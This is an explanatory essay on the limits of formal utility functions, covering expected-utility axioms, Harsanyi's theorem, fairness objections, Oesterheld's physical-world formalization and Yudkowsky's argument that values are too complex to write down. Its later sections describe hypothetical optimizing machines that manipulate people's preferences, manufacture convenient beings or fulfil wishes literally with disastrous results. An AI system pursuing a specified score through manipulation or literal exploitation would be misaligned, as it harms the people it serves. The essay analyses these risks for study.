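# Why formal definitions of utility miss parts of what people value

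## What a formal definition of utility is and how it can miss something

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose and to compare policies. Health services use similar formulas to decide which treatments to fund, and engineers write utility functions into programs that act or give advice. When an action could turn out in several ways, the usual method is to compare actions by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. A decision algorithm is a procedure, run by a computer or an office, that picks the option scoring highest on a stated objective, so it needs a definition of "better" exact enough to calculate with. Every such definition proposed so far conflicts in some cases with people's intuitions, the firm judgements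 they make about a case before consulting any theory.

An ambulance dispatcher has one free ambulance and calls from two patients. The dispatch program maximizes expected life-years. Patient A's treatment has a 0.5 probability of working, and A will gain 10 years if it works and nothing if it fails. Patient B will gain 4 years for certain. A's score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B's is 4, so the program sends the ambulance to A.

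The arithmetic is right, but many people would still object. B may have waited forty minutes when A has only just called. B may be worse off, either in severe pain now or at the end of a life full of illness. B might have small children, or the operator might have promised B that help was coming. Even with everything else equal, some people would value a sure rescue more than an even chance of a longer life. Could a better formula account for all of these considerations?

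### The theorem behind expected utility

The standard account of what a utility function can represent is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It starts from preferences between lotteries and derives numerical utilities from them. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Sending the ambulance to A is a lottery between ten years and none, and sending it to B is a lottery with only one outcome.

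Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y", X ~ Y for "equally good", and pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms as follows, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

1. *Completeness.* Either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
2. *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. *Independence.* For every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing the same third thing into both sides never changes the preference.
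4. *Continuity.* If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some p between 0 and 1 at which pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y. Every middling option has a break-even gamble between the better one and the worse one.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. This function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that the only functions that work are those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

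The numbers come from break-even gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains with three holiday destinations. For the dispatcher, the utility of no extra years is set at 0 and that of ten extra years at 1. The utility of four certain years is then the chance of ten years that the supervisor of the ambulance service considers exactly as good. A's even chance of ten years has a utility of 0.5. If the supervisor's answer is 0.4, the supervisor's utilities are proportional to life-years and the ambulance goes to A. If the answer is 0.6, B's four certain years have the higher utility and the ambulance goes to B.

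Both supervisors rank ten years first, then four, then none. They differ in the distances they assign between these outcomes, so a ranking alone is not enough for decisions under risk. Both also satisfy the axioms. The program's rule of maximizing expected life-years is therefore one of many that the theorem permits, and preferring the sure rescue need not be irrational.

But each axiom excludes something. People often break the axioms in experiments, but even someone whose judgments never wavered could have reasons to reject one. Completeness is the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who declines to compare them has a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared, but the theorem requires a complete ordering.

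Independence also rules out hard limits, which are more ordinary. Suppose the ambulance service wants the most life-years per call, provided that no more than 10% of ambulances are expected to arrive late. Plan X yields 5 life-years per call with 8% late, and plan Y yields 7 with 12% late. X is better because Y breaks the limit. Suppose each plan is then mixed half and half with plan Z, which yields 4 life-years per call with no late arrivals. The mixture with X yields 4.5 life-years with 4% late, and the mixture with Y yields 5.5 with 6% late. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with Y is better. Independence forbids this reversal, so no utility function represents the preferences of a manager who applies the limit strictly. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample of the same form, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

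### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not restrict what the preferences are about, and they need not be selfish. A dispatcher who cares only about life-years can satisfy the axioms, and so can one who cares only about waiting times or one who favours patients whose surnames come early in the alphabet. The axioms require a set of preferences to be consistent, but they do not determine which consistent set someone should have.

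It also provides no interpersonal comparison, meaning it can't establish that one person gains more than another or is better off, because each person's utilities can be rescaled. Suppose the program added up the patients' own utilities, and the ambulance is worth 0.5 to A on A's scale and 0.6 to B on B's. The total is higher if B gets the ambulance. If we double every number on A's scale, the new scale represents A's preferences exactly as well as the old one did, but now the total is higher if A gets it, by 1.0 to 0.6. Two people may even agree on every choice between holidays, including lotteries over them, while one loves the best destination and the other merely dislikes it less than the rest.

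One can set the scales by convention. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests giving everyone's utilities the same mean and variance over a set of outcomes, but it treats this as a way to share power over a joint decision and suggests using some other measure for how well people's lives go. The dispatch program also uses a convention, counting a year of A's life the same as a year of B's. Many people would accept this, but it is still an ethical premise that the programmer supplied.

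A social welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole group using information about its members, and it nearly always needs some premise of this kind.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Many disputes about utility arise because the word has at least three meanings. It can mean a record of people's choices, a measure of wellbeing, or an objective that someone has programmed into a machine.

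Utility, understood as a record of choice, is any function that represents a person's preferences. In the strictest version, which economists call revealed preference, a preference is a disposition to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete. The dispatcher always sends the ambulance somewhere, so the log will contain a choice for every pair of patients, including pairs for which the dispatcher thought there was no right answer.

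Utility in the sense of wellbeing is how good a life is for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome argues that using the same word for wellbeing and for the record of choice has led economists, and later philosophers, into plain mistakes. The main one is to assume that the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measure wellbeing. If they did, one unit of benefit for certain would be as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none, and risk to a person's good could never be bad in itself. Broome finds that implausible, and the axioms don't imply it.

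Economists disagreed about this early on. Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, pointed out in 1951 that one could square every number on the utility scale and describe the same person as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. The behaviour is identical, so the choice of scale is a convenience and has, in Arrow's words, "nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that these utilities do belong in ethics, because they express how much importance people attach to their various needs. Broome replies that Harsanyi was reading an ethical meaning into a technical term, though he adds that Harsanyi's own results, which later became famous, would have supported a better argument. Arrow was right about the definition itself, so connecting utility to wellbeing takes a further premise.

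In the third sense, utility is a machine's objective. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, the objective is a reward, a number that the program receives at each step and learns to accumulate. The designer has the preferences but the program does the maximizing, a difference that Bowling and colleagues build into their mathematics. They prove that a reward computed from the latest step alone can represent a set of preferences only if the four axioms hold together with a fifth. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to the start of two histories change the strength of the preference between them only by a fixed discount factor.

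A preference for taking turns violates the fifth axiom. Suppose residents want ambulance cover to alternate between an eastern and a western district, so which trip is better depends on where the last one went. A reward that depends only on the current trip cannot express this, because it ranks the two districts the same way every time. The designer can fix this by adding the previous trip to what the program observes, but must first notice that the previous trip matters.

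Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often fails to distinguish the three senses. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this habit to expected utility and revealed preference theory. A review of the same field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found that writers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the assumptions behind this practice: people's behaviour approximately maximizes expected utility, a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and those preferences adequately represent their values.

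Each assumption can fail separately. If an engineer fits a utility function to ten years of dispatch logs and makes it the program's objective, the program will pursue what dispatchers did, including what they did out of fatigue or habit, as though it were the patients' good. It also matters whose utility the function represents. In the textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth raise this question about a medical program that a company sells to a doctor. Its advice could reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient, and these may differ a great deal.

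### Three kinds of gap

When a formula gives an answer that people reject, the gap between the two can have three sources.

An *omission* is a gap caused by leaving something people value out of the formula's inputs. Waiting time is not an input to the dispatch program, so B's forty minutes cannot affect the result.

Some omissions are harder to spot because they concern how a decision is made. Suppose both patients would gain exactly four years and the operator tosses a coin. Expected life-years are 4 with or without the toss, yet many people think the toss is fairer than simply picking someone. *VNM expected utility theory* gives a similar example, in which a parent has two children and one car to give. If giving it to either child is equally good, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as choosing a child directly. One could make the toss better by counting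 "received it after a fair toss" as a separate, slightly better outcome, but this gives up the theorem's assumption that the source of the probabilities doesn't matter to the person choosing.

A *combination error* is a gap that arises when a formula has the right inputs but adds, weights or caps them in the wrong way. If the programmer counts each minute of waiting as one life-year, a patient with a sprained ankle who has waited an hour outranks a patient in cardiac arrest who has just called and stands to gain thirty life-years.

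A *conflict of judgements* is a gap that no formula can close, because the judgements it should match contradict one another. Suppose people hold two rules. When two patients' gains differ by a year or less, help whoever has waited longer; when they differ by more, help whoever gains more. Three patients call:

| Patient | Gain | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 years | 30 minutes |
| Q | 5 years | 20 minutes |
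| R | 6 years | 10 minutes |

Patient P comes before Q and Q before R, in both cases because of the wait. But R comes before P because their gains differ by two years. No assignment of numbers can make P higher than Q, Q higher than R and R higher than P. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and better data about the patients would not make the ranking consistent.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) centers on cycles like this one. Drawing on proofs by ethicists, Eckersley argues that every formal definition of what is good for a population violates strong intuitions. He applies this argument to medical decision software and rigidly rule-based bureaucracies as much as to future AI. He also expects an objective learned from people to contain the same conflict, because their answers to a series of paired choices will contain it.

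*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the difficulty differently, into deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and dealing with a target that changes over time. Those problems concern where a formula's target comes from, whereas omissions, combination errors and conflicts are faults in a given formula. Telling these three faults apart matters because their remedies differ. A missing input can be added and a bad weight can be changed, but a conflict forces someone to give up a judgement or stop asking for a complete ranking. A single rejected answer is seldom enough to tell which fault is responsible. For example, the objection about B's wait looks like an omission, but adding waiting time exposes the three-patient cycle, which is a conflict.

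There are five views on what to do when a formula conflicts with people's intuitions. One is to keep the formula and give up the intuitions. The others are that human values are too complex to write down, that a program can learn a utility function from people, that an objective should leave some comparisons undecided, and that utility is the wrong thing to specify. Their proponents disagree about who was at fault when people rejected real formulas, whether people's judgements are a usable standard, and how much harm an omission does once something maximizes the formula.

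## The view that the formula should stand and intuitions should give way

People have often been certain of moral judgements that nearly everyone now rejects. Harsanyi pointed out in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that most people raised in slave-holding, warlike or caste societies claimed a clear intuition that their society's practices were right. If upbringing decides what seems obvious, the fact that a formula's answer seems wrong is weak evidence against the formula. Experiments in which people's choices contradict one another are another reason to distrust intuitions. Harsanyi wanted to derive a formula from a few general premises, each harder to doubt than a judgement about a particular case, and use it to assess those judgements.

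### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the derivation in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with three premises:

1. *Individual rationality.* For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the four axioms of expected utility.
2. *Moral rationality.* The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
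3. *Ex-ante Pareto.* If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.

If all three hold, the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with positive weights. If we also assume that everyone counts equally, the weights are equal once the utilities are on a common scale.

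A case with two patients shows why. Each can have no recovery, a partial recovery or a full one. On each patient's own scale, no recovery is 0 and full recovery is 1. Partial recovery is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so for A it is as good as a 0.6 chance of full recovery. On the moral scale, 0 is no recovery for either patient and 1 is full recovery for both. Let w be the moral utility of a full recovery for A alone, and let v be the moral utility of a full recovery for B alone.

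Suppose A recovers partly and B does not recover. For A, this is as good as a 0.6 chance of full recovery, and B fares the same either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good overall. The moral utility of A's partial recovery alone is therefore 0.6w. By the same reasoning, the moral utility of B's partial recovery alone is 0.5v.

In a shared coin toss, heads gives both patients a partial recovery and tails gives neither anything. In a split toss, heads gives A a partial recovery and tails gives B one. Each patient has an even chance of partial recovery either way, so ex-ante Pareto makes the tosses equally good. Moral rationality makes the value of each toss the average of its outcomes' moral utilities. If x is the moral utility of partial recovery for both, then 0.5x = 0.5(0.6w) + 0.5(0.5v), and so x = 0.6w + 0.5v, which is a weighted sum of the two patients' utilities.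 With equal weights of 0.5, x is 0.55.

The proof assumes that any outcome for A can occur together with any outcome for B, an assumption Harsanyi did not state until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, since ethics can deal with merely possible cases.

The argument is strong because anyone who dislikes adding up people's utilities now has to say which premise is false. One candidate is ex-ante Pareto. The shared toss leaves the patients equal whatever happens, while the split toss always leaves one worse off than the other. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the premise. They would have to prefer the shared toss even though it is no better for either patient.

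Harsanyi also reached nearly the same formula another way. He imagined someone choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of ending up in every position in the chosen one. A rational chooser would maximize expected utility, which here is the mean of everyone's utility. The mean and the sum rank outcomes identically when the population is fixed, but they can rank them differently when its size varies. Harsanyi preferred the mean, whereas some defenders of the sum accept the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

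### Tossing a coin between equal claims

Diamond (1967) attacked moral rationality, and the independence axiom in particular, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose two patients, A and B, need a drug equally and there is only one dose. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. Giving it to A produces a total of 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1. The two options are equally good by total utility, but many people think the toss is better because it gives B a chance.

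*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites Judge Baldwin, who presided over the trial of a seaman called Holmes. Holmes had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Baldwin thought that drawing lots was the only acceptable way to pick the victims, and he gave two reasons. One was that lots guard against partiality and oppression. A utilitarian can easily accept this, because partiality and oppression have bad effects that a sum of utilities will include. The other was that people with equal rights should stand on an equal footing. This is Diamond's reason, and it applies even if nobody is corrupt and the draw has no further effects.

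A utilitarian can also count the fair toss as part of the outcome, as in the case of the parent with one car to give. Tossing the coin then gives the higher sum. But whoever writes the formula has to know that fairness matters and decide how much it counts. This reply therefore keeps the sum but concedes that the formula had left out something people recognised by intuition.

Harsanyi conceded nothing in his 1975 replies. Suppose a coin is tossed to decide who gets a drug, and A wins. He argued that whatever made the toss better than simply giving A the drug seems to make another toss better now, and so on for ever. He also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", since accidents of birth already distribute advantages at random. Few people would think it an improvement to redistribute everyone's genes by a second lottery.

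Epstein and Segal answer both replies. Once A has won a fair toss, B has had a fair chance and their claims are no longer equal, so there is no reason to toss again. If nature has already given people equal chances, a second lottery may add nothing either.

They also derive a formula that prefers the coin. They keep individual rationality and a Pareto premise but put two other conditions in the place of independence. One is weaker than independence: if two options are equally good, then a lottery giving them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one giving them 2/3 and 1/3. The other contradicts independence: if people disagree about which of two equally good options is better for them, an even toss between the options is better than either. The resulting formulas are quadratic. For two people, one of them is

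W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = 0.5, giving the drug to A scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores 0.75. If λ were 1, the formula would be (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options exactly as the sum does.

The drawback of this repair is that the formula must take past chances into account. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people share one unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, while one unit of money adds 2 and two units add 3. With λ = 0, which means multiplying the two utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins the health. If an official then applies the same formula again, sharing the money scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving it all to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the official abandons the plan. To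 keep to it, the official must switch to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which takes account of the chance that person 2 had and lost. Sharing the money then scores 172, and giving it all to person 2 scores 156.

Epstein and Segal see this as respect for a fair procedure. To apply it, a decision algorithm would have to record the chances everyone has had, starting from a date that their axioms don't specify. The sum requires neither the record nor the date because it treats past chances as irrelevant, but Diamond's supporters think they matter.

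### What the utilities measure and how much each person's count

Accepting every premise of Harsanyi's theorem may not commit someone to utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure wellbeing. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2, so the formula ranks the equal distribution higher even though total wellbeing is the same. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it fits Harsanyi's premises as well as utilitarianism does.

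Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but they point out that the theorem still links two attitudes that people usually treat as separate. If it is better for a person to keep a moderate level of wellbeing than to take an even chance of doubling or losing it, then it is also better to give priority to the worse off. Utilitarianism follows only if the gamble is exactly as good for the person as keeping the moderate level, which is the assumption Broome found implausible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it may be possible to defend this assumption indirectly.

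Greaves sides with Harsanyi, arguing that before decision theory the word "wellbeing" did not refer to one definite quantity. Similarly, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to define "twice as much wellbeing", and the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about words.

She may be right about the word, but a programmer still has to choose a scale. In the ambulance case, a program that maximizes expected life-years chooses patient A, but one that maximizes the expected square root of life-years chooses patient B, because that value is 2 for B and about 1.6 for A. Both programs satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so his theorem gives a reason to add but doesn't determine what to add.

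The formula also leaves open how to scale one person's utility numbers against another's. Harsanyi thought people could do this well enough by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most, and philosophical doubts about comparing needs don't justify letting everyone go hungry. Such comparisons assume that people are psychologically alike once we allow for their known differences. Nobody can test this directly, but Harsanyi replied that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

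Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. If the monster gains 1,000 units from each meal and anyone else would lose 10 by going without, maximizing total utility means giving it every meal. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell replies with a monster that begins in massive suffering. Many people who object to feeding Nozick's monster may think it right to help this one first. One explanation is that people object to giving more to a being that is already well off, which would be a reason to give priority to the worse off but not to stop adding up utility.

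Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 would also prevent the utility monster from outweighing everyone else. But then a creature whose worst possible experience is a mild itch would be treated as having as much at stake as one that can be in agony.

The philosopher R. M. Hare had a more general reason to discount intuitions about monsters. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, he argues that a good upbringing gives people simple principles that work in nearly all the situations they will meet, so it is neither surprising nor an objection to utilitarianism if those principles fail in fantastic cases. This defence is reasonable for people, who rarely meet such cases, but weaker for a program that searches a huge range of options for the highest score, because the highest-scoring option may well be very unusual.

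### Preference utilitarianism in a cellular automaton

Harsanyi took as given who the people are and what their utility functions are. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to derive both from the physical world. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Since brains obey the same physical laws as everything else, a complete formula would have to define which physical objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

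Oesterheld works with cellular automata, which are much simpler than real physics. A cellular automaton is a collection of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, with a fixed rule that determines the collection's next state from its current one. The full sequence of the collection's states is a history, h. A structure is the pattern on any finite set of cells at one time step, and no cell carries a label such as "person" or "wish".

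*Inferring what a structure wants.* Oesterheld treats each utility function u, which gives a number to every possible history, as a hypothesis about the goal of a structure s. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before anyone looks at the structure s. Oesterheld suggests assigning higher probability to goals with shorter descriptions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximize u would have chosen s. It is high when s serves u well and few other structures do. Entropy, for example, increases with or without most structures, so its increase is poor evidence that any of them has the goal of increasing it.

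Suppose, for simplicity, that a thermostat either wants the room to stay at 22 degrees or is indifferent to everything. Suppose the first hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, and that an agent who wanted 22 degrees would choose this device with probability 0.02, while an indifferent agent would choose it with probability 0.0001. The probability that the thermostat wants 22 degrees is then 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00009), or about 0.96.

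*Calculating its welfare.* The welfare of a structure is the average of all these utility functions' values for the actual history, weighted by their probabilities:

U(s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h).

If a history in which the room stays at 22 degrees has a value of 1 for an agent with that goal, and indifference always has a value of 0, the thermostat's welfare in that history is 0.96.

The value of a history is the sum of U(s) over every structure at every time step, so it includes the welfare of everything that ever exists.

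The same steps apply to people. In a later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld imagines a woman, Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. If the method works, only utility functions that reflect this goal have a high probability, so her welfare depends on what happens to the environment, even if she never finds out.

### What Oesterheld's formula leaves open

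Few people think a thermostat has any moral claim. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) accepts that it might have an extremely small one, and judges it better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. But that weighting depends on a view about how much complexity matters, and Oesterheld's formula has no separate term for complexity. He hopes that meaningless structures will be indifferent to everything and so not affect the total. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

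Overlapping structures add to the difficulty. Any finite set of cells counts as a pattern, so a pattern of ten cells contains 1,023 non-empty patterns, each with its own term in the sum. A large object contains far more patterns than a small one, and the extra patterns may not be indifferent.

The results also depend on the prior probabilities, which Oesterheld calls ultimately subjective. For the same thermostat with the same behaviour, lowering the prior that it wants 22 degrees from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the final probability from 0.96 to about 0.17.

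Interpersonal comparison of utility also remains unsolved. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in the total. Observing the structure gives no evidence for one over the other, so only the prior can favour either. Oesterheld says he either sets this problem aside or hopes that using the same method for every structure is fair enough.

The total may also fail to exist. If a history never ends and each step adds 1 to the sum, the total is infinite, and so is the total for a history in which each step adds 2. Oesterheld proposes comparing histories by summing the differences between them. The second history is ahead by 1 at every step, so it is better. But some infinite sums change value when their terms are added in a different order, and sometimes the running total of the differences never stays positive or negative. He suggests that such histories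 may be incomparable, in which case the formula gives only a partial ordering.

No computer could run the formula in full, even for a simulated automaton, because it sums over all possible utility functions and the suggested prior is itself incomputable. This affects the formula's standing as ethics as well as its usefulness, because people can't give up their intuitions in favour of its verdicts until they know what the verdicts are. Oesterheld himself says that further study might lead someone to revise or discard the formula because it differs from intuition.

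Oesterheld treats his later formula the same way. It defines happiness as believing that one's preferences are fulfilled, and it infers beliefs from the information in a person's brain. In one of his examples, Bob has seen figures that put his risk of dying in a car crash next year at 0.01%, but he feels that it is 0.0001%. Bob is happier than the formula implies, and Oesterheld counts this against the formula, so even he lets some intuitions overrule it.

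### The argument from machine ethics

In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld argues that writing ethics for a machine helps show which intuitions should give way, because it forces people to drop the ones they cannot state coherently. Almost everyone accepts "do not kill", but partly because each person can read it differently. The agreement disappears once someone defines killing precisely enough for a machine, since the definition must either include or exclude deaths that the machine foresees but does not intend, and deaths that it could prevent but does not. Oesterheld doubts that anyone can make these distinctions for every possible agent, including one that does not think in terms of cause and effect.

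He adds that the lines should not matter to the people affected. Nobody cares whether a thunderstorm has good intentions or follows rules, as long as it does no harm, and he thinks the same is true of a sufficiently powerful machine. He also objects to sharp thresholds for moral standing, since two nearly identical creatures could fall on opposite sides of one.

This is a good argument against trusting a vague rule just because everyone agrees with it, but it does not show that the intuitions behind the rule are incoherent. The preference for tossing a coin was once an informal objection to a precise theory, and Epstein and Segal turned it into axioms and a formula. Preference utilitarianism is not yet precise either. To define P(s | u), one must say what a rational agent would choose, and Oesterheld acknowledges that this seems to require solving an open problem in decision theory.

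His more ambitious claim is that preference utilitarianism has a built-in answer to the usual objections. Critics of a proposed machine ethics typically say that it would lead to dictatorship, killing people for their organs, or so much happiness that everyone is bored, and that nobody wants these outcomes. Oesterheld replies that a machine that satisfies preferences will not do what nobody wants. If people want the machine to follow strict rules, it may even have to behave as though it believed in them.

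The reply works better for preferences than for pleasure. A machine that maximized pleasant feelings might harvest organs in secret, since nobody would be upset. But Hare argues that frustrating a person's desire is against their interest even if they never find out, and Oesterheld's utility functions likewise apply to the whole history. A total based on preferences would therefore still count people's objections to secret harvesting.

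Manipulation is harder to rule out, because a machine can satisfy more preferences by changing what people want. Suppose a woman will live for 80 years, and the total adds up her welfare for each year, scored from 0 to 1. If the machine leaves her alone, her wishes are hard to meet and she scores 0.5 a year, for a total of 40. If it alters her at 20 so that she wants only what she will get anyway, her younger self is horrified and scores 0 for 20 years, but the altered woman scores 1 for 60 years. The total is then 60, so the machine alters her. It would leave her alone only if it could otherwise keep her average score above 0.75.

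Her objection is counted in the sum but outweighed. A defender of the formula could exclude preferences that come from manipulation, but would then need a definition that separates manipulation from ordinary education and persuasion. A similar problem arises even without a machine, when people have adapted their preferences to hardship. A defender could instead count what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay favours something like this, but acknowledges that different ways of idealizing preferences may give very different answers.

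A machine could also create new beings with convenient preferences. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) imagines selecting embryos for a strong desire to have been born. The resulting people might be no happier than anyone else, yet a machine maximising a total that includes the preferences of possible people would have reason to produce as many of them as it could. The being that most strongly prefers to exist might not resemble a person. Counting only the preferences that exist today may avoid this, but niplav argues that it would commit the machine to keeping those preferences as they are, although most people want room to reflect and change their values.

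The other weak point is the word "nobody", because most political disputes are about things that some people want and others don't. Oesterheld concedes that the machine would let people govern themselves "unless other preferences", or the preferences of others, are more important. Suppose 1,000 residents each have a preference of strength 1 for banning a religious practice, and ten worshippers each have a preference of strength 50 for keeping it. The ban wins by 1,000 to 500. The worshippers would win if their preferences were more than twice as strong, so the sum gives some protection to minorities with strong preferences, but no right that holds regardless of the numbers.

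Harsanyi thought utilitarians needed such rights. He recommended choosing the moral rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, and he expected those rules to include rights that nobody may violate for a small social gain, except in extreme emergencies. Without this approach, he wrote, utilitarians could not convincingly deny that they would override every individual right for the sake of social utility. Oesterheld rejects the approach. He argues that a rule to do whatever has the best consequences changes nothing, and that any other rule will sometimes require a worse outcome. So these two defenders of a single formula disagree about whether to maximize it directly when minorities most need protection.

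## The view that human values are too complex to write down

Harsanyi and Oesterheld both reduce morality to one quantity, the satisfaction of preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He argues that no single quantity is enough, because people value many separate things and no short formula contains them all. He also argues that a powerful maximizer will give up whatever the formula omits if that raises the score.

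The claim that values are separate rests on how they evolved. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that a mother's love for her child and a child's love for its mother do not derive from each other or from any other value. Evolution favoured these feelings because they helped people reproduce, but a mother cares about her daughter rather than her reproductive success.

By "complex", Yudkowsky means that even the shortest complete description of what someone values would be very long, though finite, because brains are finite. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with a utility function that is a sum of 245 parts, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, one for each human drive. A programmer who writes down ten moral principles captures rough versions of ten parts at best, and a machine that follows them loses no points by sacrificing the other 235. If the list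 includes safety but not liberty, the machine may keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Others have since proved a version of this last step.

Leaving a single value out of a formal definition may be enough to make the outcome bad. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. Another machine values the right feelings but not the facts behind them, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He claims that some omissions are this bad, but not that all are. The forum post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* agrees that values are complex but warns that they could still lead to a simple future. A monotonous future therefore doesn't prove that a value is missing.

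### The wish to rescue someone from a fire

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone in a wheelchair cannot reach their elderly mother, who is inside a burning building, but has a device called an Outcome Pump. It resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, and the user can set the chance of a reset for each outcome. For example, if heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds on a fair coin shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

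The device does not understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and a scanner, and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

The user might try again and rule out any outcome that scatters the building materials. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky goes on to list other things the user cares about, and each of them suggests a further repair:

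| What the user asks for | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| She is far from the building's centre | An explosion throws her body into the air |
| The same, with no explosion | She falls from a window and breaks her neck |
| She is outside and alive | She has terrible burns |
| She is outside, alive and unhurt | A monster carries her out and leaves her traumatized |
| She is also calm | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, far from her family |
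| She is also with her family | The family dog dies while fetching help |

Most of these gaps are omissions. The dog is different, because the user would accept its death if nothing else could save the mother, but would rather avoid it. The formula must therefore include the dog and give it the right weight, or it will contain a combination error. Yudkowsky asks similar questions about the life of a convicted murderer and every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

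The repairs keep failing because each one includes the user's judgment about an outcome but not the reason for it. The user forbids an explosion because it would kill the mother, but the formula mentions only the explosion. People also overlook dangerous plans that no human rescuer would think of, such as blowing up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds much safer than it is. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

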